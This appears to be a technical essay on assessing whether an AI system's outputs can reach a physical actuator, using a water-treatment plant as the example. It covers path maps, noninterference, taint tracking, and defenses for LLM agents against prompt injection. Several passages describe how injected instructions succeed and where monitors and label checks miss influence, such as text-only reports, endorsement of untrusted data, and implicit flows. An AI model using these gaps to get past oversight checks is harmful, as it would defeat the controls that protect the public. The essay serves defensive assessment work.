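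The adviser turns out to have four paths to the pump:

1. Adviser → operator → limiter → pump
2. Adviser → database → set-point program → limiter → pump
3. Adviser → training records → replacement controller → limiter → pump
4. Adviser → database → limiter → pump

Someone describing the adviser's job would probably mention only the path through the operator. The path through the replacement controller will not be active until the engineers install the controller, but it belongs on the map because the adviser's past recommendations are already shaping that controller. The path straight from the database to the limiter carries no dose request, but it could change the limits that apply to everyone else's requests.

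Listing every path is practical only for a small graph. A system with ten stages in a row and two alternative components at each stage has 20 components but 1,024 (2¹⁰) paths. In a larger system, the assessor can check whether any path exists without listing them all.

A forward search from the adviser is also worth running because it can expose gaps in the inventory. If the chemical-ordering service turned out to read the forecasts too, the search would reach it even if nobody had considered it dangerous.

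### Cut points

A cut point is a node whose removal breaks every path. The assessor looks for cut points by deleting each node between the adviser and the pump in turn and repeating the search. Deleting the operator leaves three paths, and deleting the database leaves two. Only deleting the limiter leaves none, so the limiter is the only cut point. If the plant had no limiter, and the operator, the set-point program and the replacement controller each commanded the pump directly, the three routes would share no node and the plant would need at least three checks to cover them.

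A cut point is the natural place for a gate, but the gate's settings need protection too. If a faulty write to the database changed the maximum dose from 3 to 30 milligrams per litre, the limiter would pass overdoses from all three sources while working as designed. The assessor should therefore also search for paths from the AI system to the settings of each gate. Here that means splitting the database into one node for forecasts and another for limits, then checking whether the adviser's account can write to both.

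Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem, in which a coding agent adds work to a codebase that it then reads as context for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgements, including any systematic errors the tests are supposed to catch. They inferred this from public documents and have not confirmed that it happens at any company.

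Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring their agents after a session ends, so a warning may arrive when reviewers have already accepted the code. A plain graph of paths cannot show this delay. It needs a note of how quickly each gate acts, because a gate that is too slow doesn't stop anything.

### Present and missing edges

A causal influence diagram gives edges a precise meaning. It is a graph without cycles, with nodes for decisions, for the outcomes a decision-maker is trying to improve, and for everything else. The value of each non-decision node depends only on the nodes with edges pointing into it and on random variation. The diagram does not give the formulas for these dependencies, so many different models can fit it.

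Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove results about what such a diagram allows. Write X(ε) for the value of some variable X when the random factors take the values ε, and X_d(ε) for its value if someone also sets the decision to d. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then

X_d(ε) = X(ε)

for every d and every ε. The decision makes no difference to X in any model that fits the diagram. A path gives a much weaker result. Everitt and colleagues show that if a path runs from a decision through X to an outcome, the decision can affect the outcome through X in at least one model that fits the diagram. It may have no such effect in the real system.

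In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades. The predictor receives each applicant's gender, so the diagram has an arrow from gender to the predicted grade. Gender carries no information about grades here, so the best possible predictor can ignore it, but a badly trained one could still use it. In the water plant, if the maximum is 3 milligrams per litre and the operator's request rises from 4 to 5, the pump still delivers 3. Changes to the request above 3 have no effect, but the operator regains influence as soon as the request falls below 3.

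An assessor who leaves out an edge makes a much stronger claim than one who draws it. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) says that a diagram's substantive assumptions lie in its missing links. In his example, farmers fumigate the soil to kill eelworms. The diagram has no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the oat crop, which assumes that they affect the crop only through the eelworms that come later. *Causal Diagrams* (2018), a blog post, quotes Felix Elwert on the same point: "Missing arrows, by contrast, represent definitive claims of knowledge."

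The plant's eight nodes allow 56 directed edges, and the map has ten. The claim that the limiter is a cut point depends on the absence of six others, the direct edges to the pump from every other node except the limiter. If the pump had a manual dial, an operator could follow the adviser's recommendation by turning it, bypassing the limiter. The assessor should record what rules out each of these six edges, such as the absence of a dial or a network account, and check that it is true.

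Plant logs alone can't establish whether the adviser's recommendation affects the dose. A hot day might raise both the recommendation and the dose from the set-point program, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. Pearl defines a causal effect by what happens when someone forces a variable to a chosen value. Forcing a variable can change only its descendants in the graph.

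### What assessors leave out

Logs are easy to omit because people treat them as the end of a process. The adviser can keep affecting doses through the plant's training records, which look like an archive, even after the plant has switched it off.

Configuration is another path to map. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed AI companies' published safety frameworks and related documents and found four enforcement mechanisms, including access controls and lists of permitted commands, but no named person or team responsible for writing the policies behind them. Companies may have such people without saying so. The map still needs a node for whoever writes a gate's policy and for anything that influences the writer. In Carlucci and colleagues' model of a company, one set of policies shapes the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring, so a careless change can weaken all of them at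 once.

People outside the organisation can also be part of a path. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) used documents, a demonstration and interviews to map a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool's provider sent some job interviews to outsourced human scorers, and recruiters would see a score without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. The water plant's equivalent might be a contractor who consults the adviser's forecasts before recalibrating a sensor.

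In one design for the same case, the municipality would use the tool's score to filter applicants and then discard the score. The map still needs an edge from the score to the final choice, because the score would already have determined which applicants the recruiters saw. Brännström and colleagues conclude that the tool's outputs would not influence later decisions, but removing the edge on that basis would overlook the effect of the filtering.

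Feedback through the physical world is harder to draw. Causal influence diagrams and the maps that Brännström and colleagues use can't contain cycles, but a plant has many. For example, the dose changes the water, a sensor measures the water, and the operator changes the dose. The assessor can avoid such cycles by giving each hour its own nodes, so that the dose at ten o'clock affects the reading at eleven. A reachability search works with or without cycles. STPA diagrams allow feedback loops but usually omit purely physical relationships, such as the spread of a fire, so the assessor has to add those separately.

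These loops can connect systems that seem unrelated. Suppose another AI system at the plant only decides how much river water to mix with well water. If the river water uses up more chlorine, the sensor reading falls and the operator raises the dose, so the blending system reaches the dosing pump through the water.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every pathway, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different structures from the same sources. Two teams could map the plant separately, then investigate every edge that only one team drew. A capable system may still create a path that did not exist when the teams drew their maps.

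A thorough map may also fail to sort AI systems into tiers, because once it includes people, logs and the water itself, nearly every system in the plant may have a path to the pump. The plant can remove some edges by changing the design. For example, moving the limits to a store that the adviser cannot write to would eliminate the path from the database to the limiter. For the edges that remain, the assessor needs a definition of "cannot affect" that is strict enough to test.

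## Defining when an output cannot affect an actuator

To put an AI system in the lowest tier, an assessor has to claim that its outputs cannot affect any harmful actuator. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined this kind of claim precisely as noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands changes what the second group can see.

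### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer treat a system as a machine that changes state as users give it commands. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting the first group's commands from a sequence never changes what the second group sees.

For tiering, the AI system takes the place of the first group and the actuator takes the place of the second. Write A(x, y) for the series of commands that the actuator receives, where y is the AI's outputs and x is everything those outputs cannot affect, such as the weather. Noninterference requires

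A(x, y) = A(x, y′)

for every x and every pair of outputs y and y′, including no output at all.

If x includes the doses that the water plant's operator enters, those doses are the same in both runs by assumption, and the comparison cannot detect the adviser's influence on the operator. The assessor therefore has to model the operator as part of the machine. Goguen and Meseguer allow this, since they meant their approach to cover manual and partly manual systems. They leave out anything people learn outside the modelled system, so if a colleague phones the operator with the adviser's recommendation, the assessor has to add that call to the model.

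A complete map with no path from the adviser to the pump is enough to establish noninterference. An assessor who finds a path can still establish it, but only by proving that the components behave in a way that keeps the adviser's outputs from affecting the pump.

Security researchers have mostly used noninterference to protect secrets, but it works equally well for protecting integrity. In 1977 Kenneth Biba proposed a model that gives every program, person and piece of data an integrity level. No program or person may read data from a lower level or write to a higher one. If the adviser has low integrity and the pump has high integrity, the adviser may not write to the store that holds the dose limits. The set-point program may read the adviser's forecasts or command the pump, but not both.

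Biba's access restrictions are meant to achieve noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proved that access rules of this general kind achieve it under certain conditions. The effects of each action must depend only on data that the actor may read, and the action must change only data that the actor may write. Without such conditions, a system can follow the access rules and still be obviously insecure.

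### Influence without copying

Suppose the plant's set-point program starts with a dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre and raises it to 2.0 if the adviser forecasts demand above 500 cubic metres an hour. Here are two runs that differ only in the forecast:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the adviser cannot affect | Same | Same |
| Forecast demand | 480 | 520 |
| What the program does | Keeps the starting dose | Raises the dose |
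| Command to the pump | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Engineers wrote both doses into the program, so it copies nothing from the forecast into the command. The forecast only determines which dose the program uses, but the commands still differ as a result, so the adviser interferes with the pump. The limiter changes neither dose because both are below its maximum of 3.

### Why one run cannot prove it

The log of the first run would look harmless because it would show a forecast of 480 and an unchanged dose, with no sign that a higher forecast would have raised the dose.

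*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why this problem is unavoidable. An inspector can check some rules one run at a time, such as a ban on sending network traffic after reading a file. Noninterference is what the paper calls a hyperproperty, a requirement on a whole set of runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in another. For a system without randomness, one pair of runs like those in the table is enough to disprove noninterference, but matching pairs prove it only if they cover every case. Ten years of uneventful logs therefore do not show that the adviser has no influence.

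Engineers can sometimes prove that an output cannot affect an actuator by analysing the program. In a method called self-composition, they copy the program, rename the copy's variables, and treat the original and the copy as one larger program. They then try to prove that if both start with the same values for everything except the AI output, they finish with the same dose. For the set-point program, the attempt would fail because of cases like 480 and 520. For systems with a finite number of states, *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues) shows that a computer can check strict noninterference in polynomial time, which means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the system.

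A proof about a design may not apply to the finished program. Suppose a specification lets the set-point program choose any dose from 1 to 3. The range of possible doses does not depend on the forecast, so the design meets some looser definitions of noninterference. A vendor could then release an update that calculates the dose from the forecast and keeps it between 1 and 3. The update follows the specification but gives the adviser control of the dose. Clarkson and Schneider identify which hyperproperties still hold after this kind of change. One of them is a stricter requirement that the system's visible behaviour be the same every time.

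Analysing code is also of limited use when plain-English instructions determine what an agent does. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an add-on that lets an agent send email. Its code always sends whatever text the model writes. One version's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, and another's tell it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who checks only the code must reach the same verdict on both. Li and colleagues prove that such a reviewer cannot safely remove the check on outgoing messages from either version.

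### Randomness, timing and termination

LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, and sensors are noisy, so two runs can differ even if the AI output has no influence. Noninterference then requires the actuator's commands to have the same probability distribution whatever the output:

P(A = a | x, y) = P(A = a | x, y′)

for every possible series of commands a. It is not enough for the same commands to remain possible. If one forecast leads to an overdose in one run in a thousand and another leads to an overdose in every second run, the possible commands are the same, but the forecast obviously matters.

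Under this definition, a single pair of differing runs no longer disproves noninterference, so testers have to repeat each run many times and compare how often each command occurs. Li and colleagues use a version of the definition with a small tolerance as a standard for their system, which checks an agent's tool calls, but they do not claim that the system meets it. They point out that a finite sample cannot settle whether noninterference holds.

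Goguen and Meseguer's test ignores timing because their machine has no clock, so a forecast that delayed a shutdown command by ten minutes could pass. The assessor can fix this by also recording when each command arrives and comparing the times. Some tolerance is necessary because computer timing varies from run to run, but it should be much shorter than the time in which harm could develop.

Many security proofs also do not cover whether a program finishes. Researchers often accept this omission when protecting secrets, since an outsider who sees a program hang may learn only one bit. The omission can be dangerous when the program controls an actuator. If an odd forecast crashes the set-point program, the pump may keep running at an old dose that is too low to kill pathogens. The assessor should therefore count a missing command as a difference between the two runs.

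### Influence only through a named gate

Strict noninterference would rule out most useful AI in the plant, because the adviser's purpose is to change doses within safe limits. Rushby discusses the same difficulty in a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. The device encrypts the body of each message but sends the header through a bypass, because the network's switches need to read it. The side where messages enter influences the side where they leave, so strict noninterference fails. But a policy that permitted all such influence would also let unencrypted messages through.

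Rushby's solution, intransitive noninterference, builds on a definition by Haigh and Young and allows one component to influence another only through named intermediaries. At the plant, the adviser may influence the set-point program, the program may influence the limiter, and the limiter may influence the pump, but the adviser may not influence the pump directly.

The comparison of two runs stays the same except that it deletes fewer of the adviser's actions. Consider these events:

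1. At 9:00 the adviser writes a forecast.
2. At 9:02 the set-point program requests a dose.
3. At 9:03 the limiter passes the request.
4. At 9:04 the adviser writes a new forecast.
5. At 9:05 the pump delivers a dose.

The strict test deletes both forecasts. Rushby's test keeps the first one because the set-point program and then the limiter acted after it. It deletes only the 9:04 forecast, which has gone through neither. If the pump delivers a different dose without that forecast, the adviser's output can affect the pump without passing through the limiter.

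Engineers do not have to compare whole runs to establish this. Rushby proved, and checked by computer, that three conditions on single steps are enough:

- What a component receives depends only on the part of the system it can see.
- A step changes that part in a way that depends only on what the component and whoever took the step can see.
- A step by someone with no permitted direct influence on the component leaves that part unchanged.

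For the plant, the last condition means that nothing the adviser writes may immediately change anything the pump reads.

In *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?* (2007), van der Meyden argues that Haigh and Young's definition still allows some flows it was meant to exclude. He also shows that Rushby's step conditions exactly match one of the alternative definitions he discusses. An assessor is therefore safer checking the step conditions than only comparing runs.

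Intransitive noninterference suits most real systems better than the strict form, but it leaves two gaps. The policy does not restrict how the adviser influences the limiter through the set-point program, so it would permit the adviser to change the dose limits that way. The assessor can close this gap by requiring strict noninterference between the adviser and the stored limits. The policy also does not specify what the limiter must stop, which Rushby treats as a separate problem, so a limiter that passed every request would comply. Meeting the intransitive standard therefore shows which gates to test, but only the strict form justifies the lowest tier.

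### A theorem for language-model agents

LLM agents are difficult to fit into these definitions because their responses are random and they may write and run new code. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a noninterference theorem that covers such agents. It applies to every program in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed in which every value carries a label showing whether it is untrusted or secret. Under the theorem, changing only the untrusted inputs does not change the probabilities of results labelled as trusted, except for differences that arise because some runs never finish.

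The proofs are in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The program that runs the agents and calls the model is also in Lean, so the theorems apply to the software itself as well as to a description of it.

The exception for unfinished runs lets the two sets of probabilities differ by at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. Suppose a program hangs in 10% of runs whatever the untrusted input contains. With one input, it might set a dose of 1.5 in 60% of runs and 2.0 in 30%. With another, it might set those doses in 50% and 40% of runs. The theorem permits this ten-point shift. If the program always finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be the same.

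An assessor who wants to rely on the theorem has to check several assumptions:

- **Labels on responses.** A response gets the label of the conversation that produced it. If the model has read only trusted text, its response counts as trusted even if it is wrong. The theorem therefore protects against untrusted data that the model reads, while tiering by reach is also concerned with the model's own mistakes. The assessor would have to label every conversation as untrusted from the start.
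- **The model's behaviour.** For any given conversation, the model's responses must follow a fixed probability distribution.
- **The system's boundary.** Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are inside the program. Real pumps and operators are outside it.
- **The developers' work.** Developers have to label data sources correctly and place a check before every sensitive tool.
- **No endorsement.** LLMbda has a command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem protects secrets even in programs that use this command, but it does not protect integrity, which is what matters for an actuator.

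Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in data that an agent reads. Across three models, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. That figure somewhat overstates how well the labels work, because about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack required a tool or file that the agent's plan would never have used.

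In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent had endorsed them. Forbidding endorsement blocks this attack but prevents some legitimate work. With no attacks, an agent using the Qwen3.7-plus model completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without it. Some of the tasks require an agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file, which strict noninterference forbids.

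### Rerunning a system with one input removed

Even when nobody can analyse a system fully, testers can rerun it with one input removed or weakened and check whether its actions change.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails are causing an agent's actions while it works. Before the agent uses a tool, AttriGuard reruns that step with the same request and history, but with the outside content rewritten to weaken any instructions in it. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, AttriGuard blocks it. Reusing the original history prevents random differences from earlier steps from building up. When comparing the two actions, AttriGuard allows small differences in wording, since the model may phrase the same action in several ways.

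He and colleagues tested the defence with four LLMs on two benchmarks. None of the prepared attacks succeeded, the agents lost about 3% of their usefulness, and the number of tokens processed roughly doubled. They then let attackers who knew how the defence worked refine their attacks over many attempts. With Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model, 6.6% of these refined attacks succeeded. Other defences that had done well against the prepared attacks let through between 29.5% and 82% of the refined ones.

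These are good results for a security filter, but passing the test does not establish noninterference. AttriGuard lets outside content supply facts and details for an action the user requested, so an action that survives the rerun may still depend on that content. He and colleagues exclude attacks that work only through text, which would leave out a misleading report that persuades a supervisor to change a dose. They also exclude cases where the user tells the agent to do whatever an untrusted file says, similar to the payment task that defeated the LLMbda agent.

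Testers can also run paired comparisons before deployment. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives an agent the same task with a malicious document and with a harmless one, then subtracts the violation rate in the harmless runs from the rate in the malicious runs. It detects violations by searching for exact strings, such as the name of a forbidden action. Detected violations are clear, but the test misses leaked secrets that the model has paraphrased. Alpay and Alpay therefore say that finding no violations does not certify noninterference.

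For tiering, the input to remove is the AI output itself. The plant's engineers could replay a day's data in a simulator with the adviser's forecasts missing, normal or extreme, and compare the commands to the pump. The result would depend heavily on which values they chose. Forecasts of 450 and 480 both give a dose of 1.5, so comparing them would show no influence, but comparing 480 and 520 would. The engineers would also have to remove every copy of an output at once, because if the operator can see the adviser's recommendation on two screens, blanking one may change nothing.

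A perfect score on a small test leaves considerable doubt about how reliably an agent resists attacks. One group of attacks in the AgentDojo tests covered 47 combinations of task and attack. Garby and colleagues calculate, using a 95% confidence interval, that an agent that resists all 47 could still have a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%. That calculation covers only attacks similar to those in the test.

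A short replay also misses influence that takes months to appear, such as the adviser's influence through the replacement controller. To test that path, the engineers would have to train a second controller without the adviser's past recommendations and compare the doses the two controllers request.

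## Tracing outputs through software

A map of the water plant shows which components might pass the adviser's influence on to the pump, but not what happens to an output inside each component. Taint tracking can supply much of that detail. For assigning tiers, it works as follows:

1. Label every AI output "tainted" where it enters the software, and everything else "clean".
2. When a program combines values, label the result tainted if any of the values is tainted.
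3. Check the label of each command just before it reaches an actuator.

If a command is tainted, an AI output may have influenced the actuator. Engineers can build the rules for tracking taint into a running program or apply them to its code without running it.

### Denning's lattice

In 1976 Dorothy Denning gave rules like these a mathematical form. In today's notation, A ⊑ B means that data with label A may flow to a place with label B, and A ⊔ B is the label of anything computed from both. Denning argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the labels form a lattice, in which A ⊔ B is the lowest label that both A and B may flow to. It follows that

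A ⊔ B ⊑ C exactly when A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C

A program can therefore combine a thousand values, keep a single label for the result, and check only that label at the end.

The simplest useful lattice has two labels, with clean ⊑ tainted. Combined data is clean if all of its inputs are clean, and tainted otherwise. If the pump is labeled "clean", it may receive only clean commands. A log file labeled "tainted" may receive anything.

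A larger lattice can also show which AI system is responsible. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list everyone who might have contributed to a piece of data. When two pieces are combined, their lists are merged. At the plant, each label could list the AI systems that contributed. If the label on a pump command listed the blending system but not the adviser, the assessor would know that the blending system, not the adviser, needed the higher tier.

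### A short program, line by line

Suppose the set-point program now averages the adviser's demand forecast with a reading from the flow meter before comparing the average with the threshold of 500 cubic metres an hour. The table traces one run under two versions of the rules, one that follows only copying and calculation and one that also follows branches.

| Line | Program | Value | Copying only | Branches included |
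|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forecast = adviser's forecast | 540 | Tainted | Tainted |
| 2 | metered = flow-meter reading | 480 | Clean | Clean |
| 3 | demand = (forecast + metered) / 2 | 510 | Tainted | Tainted |
| 4 | dose = 1.5 | 1.5 | Clean | Clean |
| 5 | if demand > 500: | True | No label | Branch tainted |
| 6 | dose = 2.0 (only if line 5 is true) | 2.0 | Clean | Tainted |
| 7 | request dose | 2.0 | Passes as clean | Flagged as tainted |

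Line 3 is an explicit flow because the program calculates demand from the forecast. Line 6 is an implicit flow because the forecast only helps determine whether the line runs. A tracker that follows only copying and calculation therefore labels the dose clean.

The usual remedy is to give the program's current position a label of its own, the program-counter label or pc. When the program enters a branch, pc takes on the label of the condition. *SPA* (2026), which describes a system for checking an LLM agent's plan before it runs, labels each step as

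L(step) = pc ⊔ L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the variables that the step uses. Line 6 uses no variables, so its label is simply pc, which is tainted.

A tracker that monitors only the running program can still miss the forecast's influence. With a forecast of 500, demand would be 490 and line 6 would not run. The dose would stay at 1.5 with a clean label, even though the forecast kept it there. To catch this, the tracker has to analyze the code and taint every variable that either side of the branch could change.

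Tracing outputs is harder with AI agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts conventional systems, whose code fixes which parts call which, with agents that work out their next steps as they go. The system in *SPA* gets around this by requiring a plan first, which can then be examined.

An assessor who misses an implicit flow can assign too low a tier. Under the copying-only rules, the adviser would appear to have no influence on the pump through this program and could be placed in the lowest tier. Finding no flow supports the lowest tier only if the tracker covers branches, including those that did not run.

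### Label creep

The opposite error is label creep, in which taint spreads until nearly everything has it. Under the rules above, a calculation can add taint but never remove it. For example, if a program subtracted the forecast from itself, the result would be tainted even though it is always zero.

Shared data makes the problem much worse. Suppose AI systems wrote 5% of the records in the plant's database, and a program reads 50 records chosen at random. The chance that at least one is tainted is

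1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The program's result is then tainted too, and if it goes back into the database, the share of tainted data rises further. Eventually every AI system that ever wrote to the database seems to reach every actuator, and the tiers no longer distinguish between systems. A tier that is too high is safer than one that is too low, but it leads to unnecessary scrutiny, and engineers who see taint everywhere may start to ignore it.

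In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how far a better layout can limit label creep. They simulated teams of 5 to 20 agents, mostly on tasks with 20 linked tool calls. Some calls introduced a "high-sensitivity" label, and any agent that encountered the label kept it. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it. The labels were meant for secrets, but taint combines in the same way.

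Labels spread least in densely connected teams, because messages went straight to the agent that needed them without tainting others on the way. Across nine layouts, the correlation between density and the spread of labels was −0.96. But denser teams have more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, a team of 5 has 10 connections and a team of 20 has 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread, but no layout prevented label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need ways to remove labels on purpose.

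They used no real LLMs or workloads, so the exact figures may not hold in practice. The advice about concentrating sensitive tools is still easy to apply. For example, the plant could let one small program read the adviser's forecasts and keep those forecasts out of the tables that everything else reads.

### Labelling what the model emits

Most tools for securing AI agents label the data going into the model. To defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in that data, they mark outside data as untrusted and are designed to keep it from steering the agent's actions. They generally treat the user's request as trusted, along with whatever the model does with trusted data.

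Assigning a tier requires labels on the model's outputs, because the model's own mistakes count too. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misread a request or make a needless tool call even when all its data is trusted, but their labels are not meant to catch these errors. A tool that stops every injection may still let through all of the model's own mistakes, so its score against attackers cannot justify a low tier.

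The machinery carries over well, though, because the rules for combining labels, the branch labels and the check before the actuator are the same in both directions. In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put one shared check immediately before any action takes effect, whichever agent or program proposed it. The check also stores values from earlier in the session, so it can match a phone number from the contacts list when it appears in an email that another agent wrote. A plant could check for AI outputs at the same point. Chen and colleagues caution that their tracking covers only the points where developers have installed it, so an assessor should treat a command with no label as unknown rather than clean.

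Tracing an adviser's outputs is easier than tracing its inputs when a forecast enters an ordinary program, because engineers can follow it through the code line by line. Tracing becomes hard again if another language model processes the forecast.

### Why a language model is hard to trace through

Line 3 of the set-point program shows that demand depends on the forecast and the flow meter. An LLM has no line of code that shows which inputs its output depends on. It produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token may depend on everything in the model's context, which is all the text it has been given and has written so far. If a model reads a hundred plant records and one is tainted, the only safe rule is to treat everything it writes as tainted.

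Matching text does not solve this, because models paraphrase and can act on a sentence without repeating any of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an LLM's equivalent of an if-statement is somewhere in its weights, where a conventional tracker cannot detect it. Checking which sources support a model's answer is not enough either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a false record in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

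*GIF* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model's output depends on one part of its input. The method slightly changes the numbers that represent that part and calculates how far the probabilities of the model's possible outputs shift. This replaces a yes-or-no label with an amount, which could greatly reduce label creep. But the measurement covers only small changes around one particular input, so it could miss a threshold further away, such as when a forecast affects the output only once it passes 500.

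### Labelling the agent's whole context

Nobody can trace data precisely through a model, so FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels the agent's conversation as a whole. The conversation starts out trusted. If the agent reads an untrusted email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and a policy blocks consequential actions from then on.

Under that rule alone, an agent could not make a payment after reading one email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables. The agent sees a variable's name and can pass its contents to a tool without reading them. If the agent needs a fact from the email, it can query a separate model that has no tools. The design can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, because one bit is too little to carry hidden instructions. But a yes or no can still be enough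 to open a valve, so an assessor of reach should not accept an answer just because it is short.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions that Garby and colleagues also used. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without label checks carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. With the checks on, FIDES carried out none. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

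| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Label checks cut the ordinary agent's average success across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and hiding data in variables raised it to 50%. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, and today's models would probably do better still. Some of the loss is deliberate, though, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file.

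The perfect security score needs some discounting. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels fitted the attacks exactly. A plant would have to choose its labels without knowing which fields attacks would use. AgentDojo's own scoring also recorded three successful attacks on FIDES, which Costa and colleagues dismissed after reviewing them by hand. The kinds of result they dismissed included attacks that changed only the agent's text, which could still mislead a supervisor.

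FIDES's formal guarantee covers only explicit flows of secrets, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. The FIDES paper argues that ruling out implicit flows as well would block too much useful work. The policy also leaves a gap for actuators, because it checks only the actions an agent takes. If a misleading report persuades an agent not to raise an alarm, there is no action to check.

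### Working out which inputs mattered

Labels on a whole context spread quickly, so *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. The method identifies those inputs and, as Costa and colleagues describe it, generates the response again from them alone. If a model can write an equally good maintenance summary without the adviser's forecast, the new summary need not be tainted.

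The 2025 journal version compares two variants of the method with a baseline that asks the model to predict the label. The method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases. This helps against label creep, but a more permissive label is not necessarily correct. The choice of which inputs to drop may depend on the dropped inputs, which is an implicit flow. If the forecast leads the method to keep one maintenance record and drop another, the forecast has influenced the summary even though the model did not see it the second time. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also notes that the method only computes labels and does not block anything. An assessor could use it to decide which paths to examine first, but not to declare a path clean.

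NeuroTaint, by Cai and colleagues, examines the log of an agent's run after it has finished. To find explicit flows, it plants a unique code in the source text and checks whether the code reaches a sensitive action. It also looks for shared strings and similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it looks for implicit flows by asking an LLM whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral. This resembles the reruns in AttriGuard, except that NeuroTaint has a model predict the outcome. NeuroTaint also saves its labels with stored data so they persist across sessions.

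To test it, they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source influences the action. In the other half, both are present but unconnected. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, using GPT-4.1-mini as the agent's model:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows detected, of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Implicit flows detected, of 40 | 37 | 17 |
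| Flows across sessions or agents detected, of 30 | 28 | 5 |
| F1 score | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real flows detected, and 1 is perfect. A detector that raised an alarm in every scenario would score 0.667, and FIDES scored even lower, a suspiciously poor result. It raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how it was connected to them. FIDES is also designed to block actions before they happen, and such a tool can reasonably stop a harmless action that follows untrusted data, which TaintBench counts as a false alarm. On two older benchmarks of unsafe actions, ToolEmu and InjecAgent, the two systems scored almost the same.

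Cai and colleagues also designed TaintBench around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is built to detect, although they fixed the scenarios and answers before comparing the detectors. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the action merely shared a topic. This weakness would matter a great deal at a water plant, where nearly every document is about water treatment.

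NeuroTaint detected only 55% of the labelled flows when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent. Some of that drop may reflect safer behaviour, since a stronger model can refuse an action before the source has influenced anything. The benchmark still counts such a scenario as a real flow, so its score doesn't distinguish a refusal by the agent from a miss by the detector.

NeuroTaint analyzes each run after it ends, so it doesn't reduce the agent's task success and adds only a quarter of a second per run, but it can't prevent harmful flows. It suits an assessor, who wants to find paths missing from the map. A flow that NeuroTaint reports is worth investigating, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence that a path is harmless.

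### Fixing the plan before reading the data

An agent can avoid part of the tracing problem by deciding what to do before it reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python. A second model extracts values from untrusted content but cannot give the planner instructions. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy then allows or refuses each tool call.

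Suppose an operator asks an agent to find the target dose in an engineer's email and request that dose from the limiter. Instructions hidden in the email cannot add a step that opens the outlet valve, because the planner has already written the program. They could still supply a false dose, but the interpreter would have recorded that the number came from an email, and the policy could block the request.

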